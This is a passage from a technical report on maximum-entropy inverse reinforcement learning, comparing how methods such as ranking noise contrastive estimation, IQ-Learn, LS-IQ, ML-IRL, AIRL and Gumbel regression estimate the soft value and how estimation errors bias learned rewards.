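The same difficulty arises one state at a time when a learner fits the Boltzmann policy directly to demonstrated actions. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) is a well-known method of this kind for robots. It trains a network that scores each pair of observation and action, and it picks the best-scoring action when the robot runs. In this report's notation the score is Q(s,a)/α, up to a constant in each state. For each demonstrated action a_0, the method draws K other actions, called negatives, from within fixed bounds, and maximises

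log [ exp(Q(s,a_0)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,a_k)/α) ],

where the sum covers the demonstrated action and the negatives. The negatives are there to estimate Z(s). Since the demonstrated action is part of the sum, the objective can never rise above zero.

The formula omits the proposal density, which is harmless if the negatives are uniform, because the density is then a constant and cancels. Singh, Tu and Sindhwani (2023), in *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies*, show that only uniform negatives have this property, a point they also credit to *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022). With any other proposal q, a flexible enough network learns the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's density to q.

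They illustrate the bias with an expert distributed as N(1,1) and negatives from N(0,1), which is the one-state example with m = 1. A flexible network would learn the score a − ½, which increases with a without limit, although the expert prefers a = 1. If the score is restricted to the form −(a − θ)²/2, the objective with many negatives is largest at θ = 2, twice the correct value.

Singh and colleagues correct the method by dividing each exponential by the proposal density, so that the objective becomes

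log [ w(a_0) / Σ w(a_k) ], with w(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / q(a|s).

This is ranking noise contrastive estimation, an existing method that they extend to continuous actions and to proposals that change during training. Its maximum is in the right place for any proposal and any number of negatives, provided the model can represent the expert's distribution and there is enough data. This holds even though the method looks like a plug-in estimate that includes the demonstrated action under the wrong density, which was the error that gave θ = 0.40 above.

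This is because the objective is the exact log-likelihood of a different problem, that of identifying the expert's action after it has been shuffled among the K negatives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the expert's action is the ratio of the expert's density to q at a_i, divided by the sum of these ratios over all the candidates. Substituting the Boltzmann policy for the expert's density cancels Z(s) and leaves w(a_i)/Σ w(a_k). As in any classification problem, maximising the log-probability of the right answer recovers the true probabilities.

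The argument requires each comparison to contain only one demonstrated action. When several demonstrations appear in the same sum, as in a batch of guided cost learning, the objective is not the log-probability of a correct answer, and the weights must use the mixture density.

At m = 2, the plug-in objective with 10 samples has no finite maximum, even when the learner draws fresh samples at every step. The ranking objective with 10 negatives does have one, at exactly θ = 2.

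A poor proposal instead slows learning. For example, if m = 5, the 10 negatives are drawn from N(0,1), and θ has reached 2, the exact gradient of the log-likelihood is 3, but the average ranking gradient is below 0.03. The expert's action is already so easy to distinguish from the negatives that they provide little further information. Singh and colleagues call this posterior collapse. Uniform negatives work badly in high dimensions for the same reason, because hardly any of them land near a sensible action.

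Their remedy is to train the proposal as well. They fit a normalizing flow, a network whose samples have a computable density, to the demonstrated actions by maximum likelihood, and use its samples as negatives when training the scoring network. The flow is not trained adversarially, and it can be much simpler than the scoring network. If the flow matched the expert exactly and there were many demonstrations, using K negatives would make the variance of the learned parameters 1 + 1/K times that of exact maximum likelihood, so ten negatives would increase it by only 10%.

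The objective's value gives a rough diagnosis. It approaches −log(K + 1), or −2.40 for K = 10 negatives, when both the flow and the scoring network fit the expert well. A quick rise to zero indicates posterior collapse.

The idea also has a binary version, in which a classifier judges each action separately as coming from the expert or from the proposal, and Z(s) does not cancel. Singh and colleagues report an earlier finding that this version needs a model that is already normalised in every state. Adversarial reward learning has a similar structure. Finn, Christiano and colleagues prove that a sample-based form of maximum-entropy reward learning is equivalent to a generative adversarial network whose classifier is given the generator's density.

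Because Z(s) cancels, adding any number c(s) to every Q-value in a state leaves the ranking objective unchanged. The method therefore learns how much better one action is than another in the same state, but it does not estimate V(s). To get a reward from the learned Q-values, the learner must still compute the soft value of the next state, which reintroduces the estimation error.

### Errors passed through the Bellman equation

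Start with the forward problem, where the reward is known and the learner computes Q and V by repeated backups. Suppose each backup makes V̂ too low by the same amount, 0.05. The error in the next state's value comes back multiplied by γ, and the backup adds a new −0.05, so the total error E satisfies

E = −0.05 + γE.

At γ = 0.99 this gives E = −5, though the error has only reached about −3.2 after 100 backups. As long as episodes cannot end early, a uniform error of this kind lowers every action's Q equally, so it does not change the Boltzmann policy.

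An uneven error does change behaviour. Let b(s) be the bias of the backup in state s at the solution, so that V̂(s) = W(s) + b(s), where W(s) is the exact soft value of the computed Q̂. Then

Q̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[b(s′)] + γE[W(s′)].

This is the exact soft Bellman equation for the reward r(s,a) + γE[b(s′)]. Since b is usually negative, the computed policy avoids states whose values the sampler underestimates.

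In reward learning the direction reverses. Some methods first fit Q to the demonstrations and then solve the Bellman equation for the reward:

r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V̂(s′)].

If Q is correct and V̂(s) = V(s) + e(s), where the error e depends only on the state and is zero wherever an episode has ended, then the learned reward is r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) − γE[e(s′)].

The effect is easier to see after removing potential-based shaping. For any function Φ of the state, adding γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). The differences between actions stay the same, and so does the Boltzmann policy. Choosing Φ = e gives

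r̂(s,a) + γE[e(s′)] − e(s) = r(s,a) − e(s).

The learned reward produces the same behaviour as the true reward plus a bonus of −e(s) for being in state s, where e(s) is the estimated soft value minus the true one. If a state's value is underestimated, e(s) is negative, so the bonus is positive and makes the state more attractive.

The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 each time it visits a state with e(s) = −0.05. A single visit hardly matters, but if the agent can stay there, the bonus adds up to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 in discounted reward. At α = 1, that is enough to make an action leading there about 150 times as likely. A sampler trained on the demonstrations will often do worst in states the expert never visited. When it does, the bonus draws the agent toward those states.

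Q needs to be correct only up to a number c(s) in each state, which demonstrations don't determine. That number shifts V by the same amount and adds only a shaping term to the reward. The result also assumes that whoever uses the reward computes soft values accurately. An agent that repeats the same error recovers the original Q, because adding γE[V̂(s′)] back to r̂ undoes the subtraction. A test that retrains a policy with the same proposal and number of samples can therefore miss the problem, and the reward may fail only when someone uses it with a different algorithm.

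Random transitions cause a separate bias, even if V is exact. The squared Bellman error of a single observed transition equals, on average, the square of the mean Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of V(s′). Minimising it therefore favours Q-functions whose next-state values vary little. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) removes the variance term by training a second function ζ(s,a) to predict V(s′) and subtracting γ² times its squared prediction error. The same function gives the average next-state value needed to compute the reward, so no transition model is needed.

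If V(s′) is estimated from samples, the noise in the estimate adds to this variance. The correction also removes that noise, provided both squared terms use the same draw of V̂(s′). It cannot remove the estimate's bias, because ζ learns to predict the average of V̂, and any error in that average carries over into the reward.

### What experiments have measured

Few experiments isolate the effect of gradient error on a learned reward, and none appears to do so for a soft value estimated by sampling over continuous actions. The closest comparison uses a small discrete problem. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two original algorithms for maximum-entropy reward learning, published in 2008 and 2010, compute only approximate gradients when transitions are random. They derived an exact algorithm and compared all three on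 FrozenLake, a grid of 16 states with four actions and random transitions.

For their measure, they take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, score it by the true reward, and add up its shortfall over all states. Each algorithm learned from 50 demonstrations, and they repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Gradient | Shortfall in value | Log-likelihood of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
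| Exact | 55.2 | −133 |
| Approximate, 2008 algorithm | 634.0 | −336 |
| Approximate, 2010 algorithm | 596.7 | −365 |

The 2008 algorithm had the same shortfall in every repeat, to the reported precision, as one would expect from a systematic error. The exact gradient also left a shortfall, which Snoswell and colleagues traced to demonstrations in which the expert failed to reach the goal. It fell to zero when they excluded those demonstrations.

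They also fitted rewards to taxi routes in Porto, using a road network of 292,604 segments. The exact algorithm predicted held-out routes better than the 2008 algorithm, which did far worse than assuming that drivers take the shortest path. This shows that approximate gradients can ruin a learned reward. But the error came from a shortcut in a sum over discrete paths, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much harm comes from estimating the soft value with, for example, 50 sampled actions.

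The best evidence for continuous actions is still the point-mass test of guided cost learning, where dropping the importance weights gave the wrong variance. That test changed the quantity being estimated but did not vary the number of samples. Singh and colleagues used ranking noise contrastive estimation to train policies that matched or beat diffusion models on path planning and block pushing, but they measured the policies' behaviour and did not recover rewards.

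The language-model experiments of Cheng and colleagues and Sabbaghi and colleagues come closer to isolating the estimator's effect, since they vary the number of samples or switch a bias correction on and off. But both train policies on fixed rewards, so they leave out the mechanism that makes the error most dangerous in reward learning, in which the optimiser moves the reward to where the normaliser is worst estimated. A direct test would need less compute. It would use a known reward with one or two action dimensions, generate demonstrations from the exact Boltzmann policy for that reward, and vary only the number of samples used for V̂.

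## Letting a learned policy stand in for the integral

The accuracy of a sampled estimate of the soft value depends on the proposal distribution, and the best proposal is the Boltzmann policy. Reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous actions already train a network to approximate that policy so that the agent can choose actions. Several reward-learning methods use this network to avoid estimating the integral of exp(Q/α) from weighted samples. IQ-Learn replaces V with an average under the policy. Maximum-likelihood methods estimate the reward gradient from the policy's trajectories, so they don't need V. Adversarial methods learn the normaliser as part of a classifier.

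### The policy bound

The policy bound V^π(s) is the single-sample estimate averaged over a policy π. Let π_Q be the Boltzmann policy for Q. Substituting Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π_Q(a|s) gives

V^π(s) = E_π[Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)] = V(s) − α KL(π‖π_Q).

Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, trains its policy to maximise V^π(s), so improving the policy also tightens the bound. Blumenthal and colleagues note that a KL objective of this kind has the form of a free energy in physics. Here, the free energy is −V^π(s).

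A small error in the policy barely changes the bound but can noticeably bias the reward gradient. In the running example, where Q(a) = −a²/2 and α = 1, the policy N(0.1,1) has the wrong mean by 0.1, but V^π is only 0.005 below V. With π fixed, the derivative of V^π with respect to the parameters of Q is the average of ∇Q under π, while the derivative of V is the average under π_Q. If ∇Q is the action a, the policy gives 0.1 instead of the correct value, 0.

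### Comparison with the plug-in estimate

Suppose we draw M actions from π and compute Q − α log π for each one. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the policy bound. By Jensen's inequality, the plug-in estimate from the same actions is never smaller than this average. Both are at most V in expectation, so the plug-in estimate has the smaller bias as an estimate of V.

For the four actions sampled earlier from N(1,1), the plain average is 0.519 and the plug-in estimate is 0.875, while V is 0.919. Drawing more actions helps only the plug-in estimate, because the plain average converges to the policy bound, 0.419.

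The plug-in estimate is therefore the better choice when we want the value of V and can evaluate Q several times per state. The policy bound suits training with one sampled action per state better, because its noise averages out over many updates. That noise also depends on the variance of the log weights, which is often finite even when the weights have infinite variance. In the running example, a correctly centred policy with variance 0.4 gives weights with infinite variance, but the variance of its log weights is 0.18.

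### What a Gaussian policy misses

Soft actor-critic usually has a Gaussian policy. In the earlier problem with equal peaks at 5 and −5, a Gaussian on one peak gives V^π = 0.919, which is log 2 below V. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks gives about −1.70, because it puts most of its probability on actions with low Q. Policy training therefore settles on one peak. In general, if a policy is the Boltzmann policy restricted to a region and renormalized, and that region holds a fraction p of the Boltzmann policy's probability, then V^π is α log(1/p) below V.

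Finn, Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in fitting only one peak when the aim is to generate behaviour, because a simple policy that does so produces realistic actions. If the policy spread over all the peaks, it would put much of its probability between them, where no expert acts.

For learning a reward, the missing peak is a serious problem. Let the peak at −5 have an adjustable height h:

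exp(Q(a)) = exp(−(a − 5)²/2) + exp(h − (a + 5)²/2).

If a fraction p of the demonstrations lie near −5, the correct height is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for p = 0.9. Now replace V by the bound from the best single Gaussian. It sits on the higher peak, so V^π = 0.919 + max(0, h), and the learner maximises

p·h − max(0, h) + constant.

The maximum is at h = 0 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the learned reward is the same at both peaks whether the expert chose the left one 10% or 90% of the time. This calculation assumes the policy can always reach the higher peak. But gradient training will rarely move a Gaussian policy across the gap, and if the policy stays on the right peak, h rises without limit. The plug-in estimate doesn't fix this if its samples come from the same policy, since none of them land on the other peak.

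### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from a game between a reward and a policy. With α = 1, the reward maximises, and the policy minimises, the expert's expected reward minus the policy's expected reward and entropy, less a penalty on the reward. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, through

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)].

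The learner can therefore search over Q and never represent the reward separately. After this substitution the policy's expected reward and entropy telescope to its value at the start, leaving

J(π,Q) = E_E[ φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)]) ] − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s_0)].

E_E averages over the expert's states and actions, with later steps discounted. The function φ contains the penalty. A common choice is φ(x) = x − cx², which discourages large rewards.

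For a fixed Q, the policy that minimises J is the Boltzmann policy. When actions are discrete, V(s) is the log of a finite sum, so we can compute it exactly and drop the policy, leaving a single maximisation over Q. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is then concave in Q, though it may not be concave in the weights of a neural network.

When actions are continuous, they train a soft actor-critic policy and use V^π in place of V. One round of training has two steps:

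1. With π fixed, change Q to increase J(π,Q).
2. With Q fixed, change π to increase the average of Q − log π.

In practice, one action a′ sampled from the policy at s′ is enough to estimate V^π(s′). *RIZE* (2025), a later imitation-learning method, writes the operator using this single-sample estimate, Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′), where α is the temperature.

Garg and colleagues found that estimating the start-state term directly made the learner overfit V^π(s_0). They replaced it with the average of V^π(s) − γV^π(s′) over many transitions, half from the expert and half from a buffer of the policy's experience. The two forms are equal when the transitions follow the discounted visits of any single policy. A buffer of old experience meets this condition only approximately. Using a slowly updated copy of Q also helped with continuous control.

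After training, the reward of a transition is Q(s,a) − γV^π(s′), so any gap between V^π and the exact soft value carries over into the reward. If Q is correct, the learned reward behaves like the true one plus a bonus for being in each state, as it does with sampled values. Here the bonus is α KL(π‖π_Q). With α = 1, a policy that covers only one of two equal peaks in a state adds log 2 per visit. At γ = 0.99, an agent that could stay in that state would collect about 69 in extra discounted reward, provided that it computes its own soft values accurately.

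The penalty also affects which reward IQ-Learn returns. Kang shows that without it, and with exact V, J is the average log-probability of the expert's actions under the Boltzmann policy. Adding any function of the state to Q does not change this average. The penalty selects one reward from the resulting family of shaped rewards, but the demonstrations provide no evidence that this reward is the expert's.

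### When the policy lags behind Q

Leave out the penalty and use the same telescoping on the expert's states. The objective with a learned policy becomes

J(π,Q) = E_E[log π_Q(a|s)] + E_E[KL(π‖π_Q)].

The first term is the log-likelihood we want to maximise. The second is the gap in the policy bound, and it enters with a plus sign. The Q update can therefore raise J either by increasing the likelihood of the demonstrations or by moving the Boltzmann policy away from the policy network. The policy update then has to close the gap, which is why the continuous version is still a max-min problem.

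The one-state problem with reward −(a − θ)²/2 shows what happens when it doesn't keep up. Let the demonstrations have mean m and the policy be N(μ,1). The objective reduces to

θ(m − μ) + constant.

With the policy fixed, the objective that uses the bound is linear in θ, so it has no maximum unless μ equals m. The plug-in objective has a maximum whenever m lies between the smallest and largest samples, so it limits the damage from a stale policy better than the bound does.

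If the reward and the policy both take small gradient steps, θ and μ converge to m, but their path depends on their relative speeds. Suppose m = 2 and both start at 0. When they move equally fast, θ climbs to about 2.6 before settling at 2. When the policy moves a hundred times more slowly than the reward, θ climbs past 20. The overshoot disappears once the policy moves at least four times as fast as the reward. That ratio is specific to this example, but updating the policy faster, or the reward more slowly, is a general remedy.

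### Stability problems and LS-IQ

Garg and colleagues report nearly expert behaviour on simulated robots from a single demonstration, including a score of 5,227 on a humanoid walking task where the expert scores 5,313. Other groups have found the method harder to train. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) describe its training as unstable. They could not match some of the published scores, so they quoted the original figures for two of their five tasks. They suspect an inaccurate soft Q-function is the cause.

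Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, trace much of the instability to the penalty. Let d_E and d_π be the densities of the expert's and the policy's visits to a state and action. If the penalty is c times the expert's average squared reward, the best reward for fixed visits is

r = (1 − d_π/d_E) / (2c).

At c = 0.5, a pair that the policy visits 100 times as often as the expert gets a reward of −99, and there is no lower limit. Penalising squared rewards on an equal mixture of expert and policy data instead gives

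r = (d_E − d_π) / (c(d_E + d_π)),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. The same pair now gets −1.96. The published IQ-Learn code for continuous control already used the mixture. Al-Hafez and colleagues explain why it helps, and also show that it makes the usual policy update wrong. The penalty now depends on where the policy goes, so the correct update must also take account of the squared rewards the policy will meet.

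They make several changes:

- An additional network predicts the policy's future squared rewards, which restores the correct policy update.
- The implicit reward has fixed regression targets, 1/c on expert data and −1/c on policy data. Training then amounts to minimising a squared Bellman error.
- Rewards within these limits cannot add up to more than 1/(c(1 − γ)) in size, or 200 for c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Al-Hafez and colleagues can therefore clip the targets for Q on policy data and fix them on expert data.
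- Clipping needs a Q-function without entropy, because the entropy of a continuous policy has no natural limit. A separate network predicts the entropy, and the policy update adds it back.
- The learner no longer assumes that the reward is zero forever after an episode ends. That assumption can make an agent prefer to end episodes early or to prolong them, whatever the expert did.

Al-Hafez and colleagues report more stable training and better results than earlier methods, especially on tasks where episodes can end early. Their aim is imitation, however, and the method has a drawback for reward learning. As the policy's visits approach the expert's, the numerator in the mixture formula goes to zero, and so does the reward. The entropy term prevents an exact match, so some reward remains, but its size depends on c and the entropy weight as well as on the expert's preferences.

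### Maximum-likelihood learning without a soft value

Neither of the two averages in the reward gradient contains V. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep an explicit reward network and estimate the model average by running the current policy. Each iteration of their algorithm, ML-IRL, does the following:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy proportional to exp(Q).
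3. Draw one expert trajectory and run the new policy once.
4. Add up the discounted ∇r along each trajectory and subtract the policy's total from the expert's.
5. Move the reward parameters a small step along the difference.

Unlike guided cost learning, ML-IRL does not reweight its trajectories, so it has no weight variance to control. However, any mismatch between the policy and the model directly biases the gradient.

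The size of that mismatch depends on how suboptimal the policy is. Applying the policy-bound identity at every step of an episode, with the exact soft Q-function for the current reward, shows that the policy's soft return falls short of the best possible by

α E_π[ Σ γ^t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_θ(·|s_t)) ],

where π_θ is the optimal policy for that reward. When this shortfall is zero, the gradient is correct apart from sampling noise. When it is small but positive, the gradient can still be wrong about actions the policy never takes. In the two-peak problem the shortfall is log 2, but a one-peak policy contributes nothing to the gradient for the other peak.

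In a problem with one action, ML-IRL and unpenalised IQ-Learn have the same gradient, m − μ in the example above, so a slow policy makes both overshoot in the same way. They differ over longer horizons, where IQ-Learn subtracts an estimated V^π(s′) to get its reward and ML-IRL takes the reward directly from its own network.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the alternation converges. The reward steps are small, which gives the policy time to adjust as the reward changes. With K iterations and a reward step size proportional to 1/√K, two averages over the iterations are at most a constant times 1/√K: the largest gap between the log-probabilities of the current policy and the optimal policy for the current reward, and the squared length of the exact reward gradient. Running a hundred times as many iterations therefore cuts the bound by a factor of ten.

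The theorem requires the distribution of states under every policy to approach its long-run form at a geometric rate. It also requires the reward's gradient to be bounded and to change smoothly with the parameters, which rules out a quadratic reward over unbounded actions. The theorem guarantees a point where the gradient vanishes, which is the global optimum only if the reward is linear in its parameters.

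The proof also assumes that step 2 is exact. For continuous actions, drawing from a density proportional to exp(Q) is the original problem again, so Zeng and colleagues replace the exact step with a few updates of soft actor-critic. The theorem doesn't cover that version or bound the error from a Gaussian policy that cannot match the Boltzmann policy.

In their tests with one demonstration, a reward on states and actions led to a score of 4,984 on a four-legged walking task. They quote 4,363 for IQ-Learn, and the expert scored 5,926. On the Half-Cheetah running task, IQ-Learn did better, with 4,176 against 4,087. These scores measure imitation, and a policy can imitate well under a reward that would fail elsewhere.

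ML-IRL needs to run its policy in the environment. Kang describes a later offline version that fits a transition model to the data and runs the policy in that model. It adds a penalty to discourage extrapolating value estimates far beyond the data. Errors in the transition model then add to those from the policy.

### Learning the normaliser by classification

In adversarial training, the policy learns to produce samples that a discriminator mistakes for demonstrations. Finn, Christiano and colleagues give the discriminator a particular form. With R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory and q(τ) for its density under the policy, the estimated probability that τ came from the expert is

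D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

The classifier's log-odds are R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). It is an ordinary classifier except that it subtracts the sample's known log-density and its trainable intercept is −log Z.

For a fixed reward, the best Z makes D average exactly one half over an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. Finn, Christiano and colleagues show that this is the same equation as

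Z = E_mix[ exp(R(τ)) / (½ exp(R(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ)) ].

The right-hand side is the mixture importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, with the model's density replacing the unknown density of the demonstrations. At this Z, the discriminator's reward gradient equals the gradient of the sampled likelihood with the mixture densities held fixed. The policy maximizes the average log-odds of its samples, which equals its expected reward plus its entropy minus log Z, so training the policy tightens the policy bound.

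In the one-dimensional running example, we can estimate V by fitting the classifier's intercept to the four policy actions drawn from N(1,1) earlier and four demonstrations, −1.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The log weight of each action is 1.419 − a, and the fitted log Z is the value that makes the eight probabilities average one half. This gives 0.97, close to the true 0.919. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so no single action can dominate the equation the way it can dominate an average of weights.

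This estimate relies on the reward being nearly right. Suppose the demonstrations and the policy both follow N(0,1), but the current reward is −(a − 1)²/2. The true log Z is still 0.919, but the classifier's estimate converges to 0.419 even with unlimited data, because its training assumes the demonstrations were drawn from the model implied by the current reward. Its gradient with respect to the preferred action is about −0.41, which has the right sign but is too small, since the exact gradient is −1.

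### Adversarial learning on single transitions

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that classifying whole trajectories led to very poor learning, which they attribute to high variance. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies one transition at a time:

D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / (exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s)).

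There is no separate Z, so f has to absorb the normaliser of every state. If the policy has matched the expert and f is flexible enough, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere. Then f equals log π(a|s), which is Q(s,a) − V(s) at α = 1. To separate the reward from the soft value, Fu and colleagues write

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the learned reward and h takes the place of V. The classifier thus learns a soft value without integrating over actions.

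Kang derives the condition under which this classifier follows the maximum-entropy gradient. The product of exp(f), the probability that the policy reaches s at a given time, and the probability of the transition to s′ must equal both the expert's distribution of transitions at that time and the distribution implied by the learned reward. Kang calls this sampler consistency. When both equalities hold, the model already reproduces the expert and the exact likelihood gradient is zero, so AIRL has the right stopping point. Away from that point, the classifier's gradient only approximates the likelihood gradient, and the −0.41 above is a one-step example of the error.

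Reaching that point still doesn't guarantee the right reward. Kang proves that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h equals V up to a constant, if:

- the true reward and g depend only on the state;
- transitions are deterministic;
- every state can follow some other state, and the states are linked through shared predecessors;
- training reaches the exact optimum.

If g may also depend on the action, any function h fits equally well, because g can compensate for it. When transitions are random, f depends on which next state occurred, while Q(s,a) − V(s) does not, so f may be unable to match it exactly.

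Experimental results for AIRL are mixed. Fu and colleagues report that it imitated about as well as a leading adversarial method that recovers no reward, and did far better when the environment changed after training. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of their imitation results because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning, and they cite others who found the same. Alternating updates may partly explain the poor performance, since the policy has to keep adapting to a classifier that changes at every step.

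## Fitting the soft value by regression

Adversarial methods learn the soft value as part of a classifier. Another option is to train a network V(s) by regression on sampled values of Q, using a loss that is minimized by the soft value instead of the mean. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) use this loss for reinforcement learning in *Extreme Q-Learning* and call the technique Gumbel regression.

### The loss and its minimum

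Fix a state and choose a reference distribution μ over actions. The loss for a candidate value v is

J(v) = E_μ[exp(z) − z − 1], with z = (Q(s,a) − v)/α.

The term inside the average is zero at z = 0 and positive everywhere else, but it is far from symmetric. It is about 142 at z = 5 and about 4 at z = −5, so an action much better than v pulls v up harder than an equally bad one pulls it down. The derivative is

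J′(v) = (1 − E_μ[exp((Q(s,a) − v)/α)]) / α,

which is zero when the average of exp((Q − v)/α) equals 1. Solving for v gives

v = α log E_μ[exp(Q(s,a)/α)].

The second derivative is always positive, so this is the only minimum.

If μ is uniform over a set of actions with volume B, adding α log B to v gives the ordinary soft value. In the running example, with Q(a) = −a²/2, α = 1 and μ uniform on [−5,5], the regression converges to −1.384. Adding log 10 ≈ 2.303 gives 0.919, the correct soft value.

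For any other μ with a known density, regressing on Q − α log μ(a|s) instead of Q gives V directly. At α = 1 these targets are the log importance weights. For the four actions drawn earlier from N(1,1), the regression loss is smallest at 0.875, which equals the plug-in estimate. At that point the four values of exp(z) are 2.33, 0.95, 0.52 and 0.21, and they average 1.

If the demonstrated actions are used as the sample from μ without their density, regression gives the wrong soft value. For example, when the expert follows N(0,1/θ) and Q(a) = −θa²/2, it gives −0.347 for every θ, whereas the true soft value is ½ log(2π/θ).

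The name comes from a different derivation, in which Garg and colleagues assume that the errors in Q follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random values, and obtain the loss by maximum likelihood. They found that the Gumbel curve fitted the errors of soft actor-critic well on two simulated robots and less well on a third. Estimating a soft value from a fixed Q does not require this assumption, because the first-order condition holds whatever the distribution of Q.

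### What an unbiased gradient gains

The regression loss is an average over actions drawn from μ, and the logarithm appears only in its minimizer. Even one sampled action therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the loss's gradient, whereas the plug-in estimate is biased because it takes the logarithm of a sample average.

Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood*, put the same idea inside maximum likelihood. They start from the inequality

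log Z ≤ Z exp(−b) + b − 1,

which holds for every number b, with equality at b = log Z. Replacing log Z by the right-hand side gives an objective to maximise over both the model's parameters and b. At α = 1, for a problem that ends after one action, it is

E_D[r_θ(a)] − b − exp(−b) Z_θ + 1.

The objective is linear in Z, so importance sampling estimates its gradients without bias. Maximising the objective gives the exact maximum-likelihood solution for any proposal that covers the action space. The objective is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood, whereas the plug-in objective is an upper bound. When the normaliser depends on an input, such as the state, a network b(s) replaces the single number.

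The earlier example had reward −(a − θ)²/2, demonstrations with mean 2, and samples from N(0,1). With 10 fresh samples per step, the plug-in objective had no finite maximum, while the new objective has its maximum at θ = 2 even with one sample per step. But its gradient with respect to θ is very noisy. At the solution, the gradient's standard deviation is about 16.5 for one sample and 5.2 for ten, so the learner needs many small steps.

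An error in b multiplies the model average in the reward gradient by exp(log Z − b). If the reward rises quickly and b lags log Z by 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, and the larger average pushes the reward back down. A slow value network is therefore less dangerous than a slow policy in IQ-Learn, where the lag lets the reward overshoot.

Senetaire and colleagues tested their objective on problems such as predicting a steering angle from an image, where it beat a binary form of noise contrastive estimation. On two of the image tasks, performance stopped improving beyond about 64 samples per input. They also report both the lower bound and the importance-sampling upper bound, which gives a check on the normaliser. For one dataset with eight variables, the bounds on the average log-likelihood were 5.73 and 7.74 even with 20,000 samples, a gap of two nats that leaves the normaliser poorly determined.

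### What the regression does not solve

The fitted soft value can be biased even when the gradients are unbiased. If the learner draws M actions per state once and reuses them, a network flexible enough to fit each state separately returns the plug-in estimate, and so has the same bias. With one action per state and a uniform μ, the network returns that action's Q. Drawing new actions at each update avoids this bias, and is easy when μ is known and Q is a network.

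A network that must give two states the same value makes the opposite error. If their soft values are 0 and 4 and α = 1, the best shared value is log((1 + e⁴)/2) ≈ 3.3, well above the mean of 2. A constant learning rate also causes an upward error, because v keeps fluctuating. Once the fluctuations reach a steady state, the average of exp(−v/α) equals exp(−V/α), so by Jensen's inequality the average of v is above V. The excess is roughly the variance of v divided by 2α.

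The larger problem is that rare good actions still carry most of the information. At the correct v, the variance of the gradient from one action is the relative variance of the importance weights divided by α². For the ten-dimensional example with uniform actions, that relative variance is about 32,000. Nearly every sampled action lowers v slightly, and an occasional good one raises it a lot. These jumps become very large at low temperatures. When α = 0.1, an action whose Q exceeds v by 1 has exp(z) ≈ 22,000.

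Garg and colleagues prove a bound on how far an estimate from a finite sample can rise above the true value. The bound does not cover the more common failure, in which the estimate is too low because the sample contains no good actions.

### Extreme Q-learning and attempts to stabilise it

Extreme Q-learning uses the regression to solve problems with a known reward. It repeats three updates:

1. Fit V to the current Q by Gumbel regression.
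2. Fit Q to r + γV(s′) by squared error.
3. Train the policy toward actions with high Q.

The second update uses squared error because, when transitions are random, the exponential loss would produce a log-average-exponential over next states. This would overweight lucky transitions, as the trajectory model does.

When learning from a fixed dataset, Garg and colleagues take μ to be the policy that generated the data, so the algorithm never evaluates Q on actions outside the dataset when it fits V. The resulting soft value is relative to that policy and penalises departures from recorded behaviour. Reward learning under the ordinary entropy model needs a uniform μ or a density correction, and the network must then estimate Q for actions outside the dataset.

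Garg and colleagues report that training became unstable in about one in six runs on two of their online tasks, and they restarted those runs. As safeguards, their code clips z, usually at ±7 for fixed datasets, and divides the loss by the largest exp(z) in the batch unless that value is very small.

Both safeguards change the fitted value. Clipping removes the gradient from any action whose Q exceeds v by more than 7α. It also removes the gradient from very bad actions, which would otherwise lower v. Dividing by the largest term shrinks the updates from batches that contain a rare good action, and so lowers the fitted value.

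Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion*, replace the exponential with the first terms of its series:

E_μ[ z²/2! + z³/3! + … + zⁿ/n! ], with n even.

At n = 2 the loss is squared error, and v is the mean of Q. As n grows without limit, v approaches the soft value. Omura and colleagues describe the choice of n as a trade-off between stability and optimality. The series grows more slowly than the exact exponential loss for good actions, but much faster for bad ones. At z = −10 the exact loss is about 9, while the loss with n = 8 is about 1,350. If μ includes many bad actions, they dominate the fit.

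*Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential loss when fitting the value. If the differences Q − V follow the assumed Gumbel distribution, Q is below V for a fraction 1 − 1/e ≈ 63.2% of actions. The method therefore fits V as the 63.2% quantile of Q, using a loss with a bounded gradient. It estimates the temperature in each state from the gap between this quantile and a second one at about 83%.

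The running example, again with μ uniform on [−5,5], shows how far each change moves the answer.

| Loss | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| Gumbel regression, exact | −1.38 |
| Gumbel regression, z clipped at ±7 | −1.17 |
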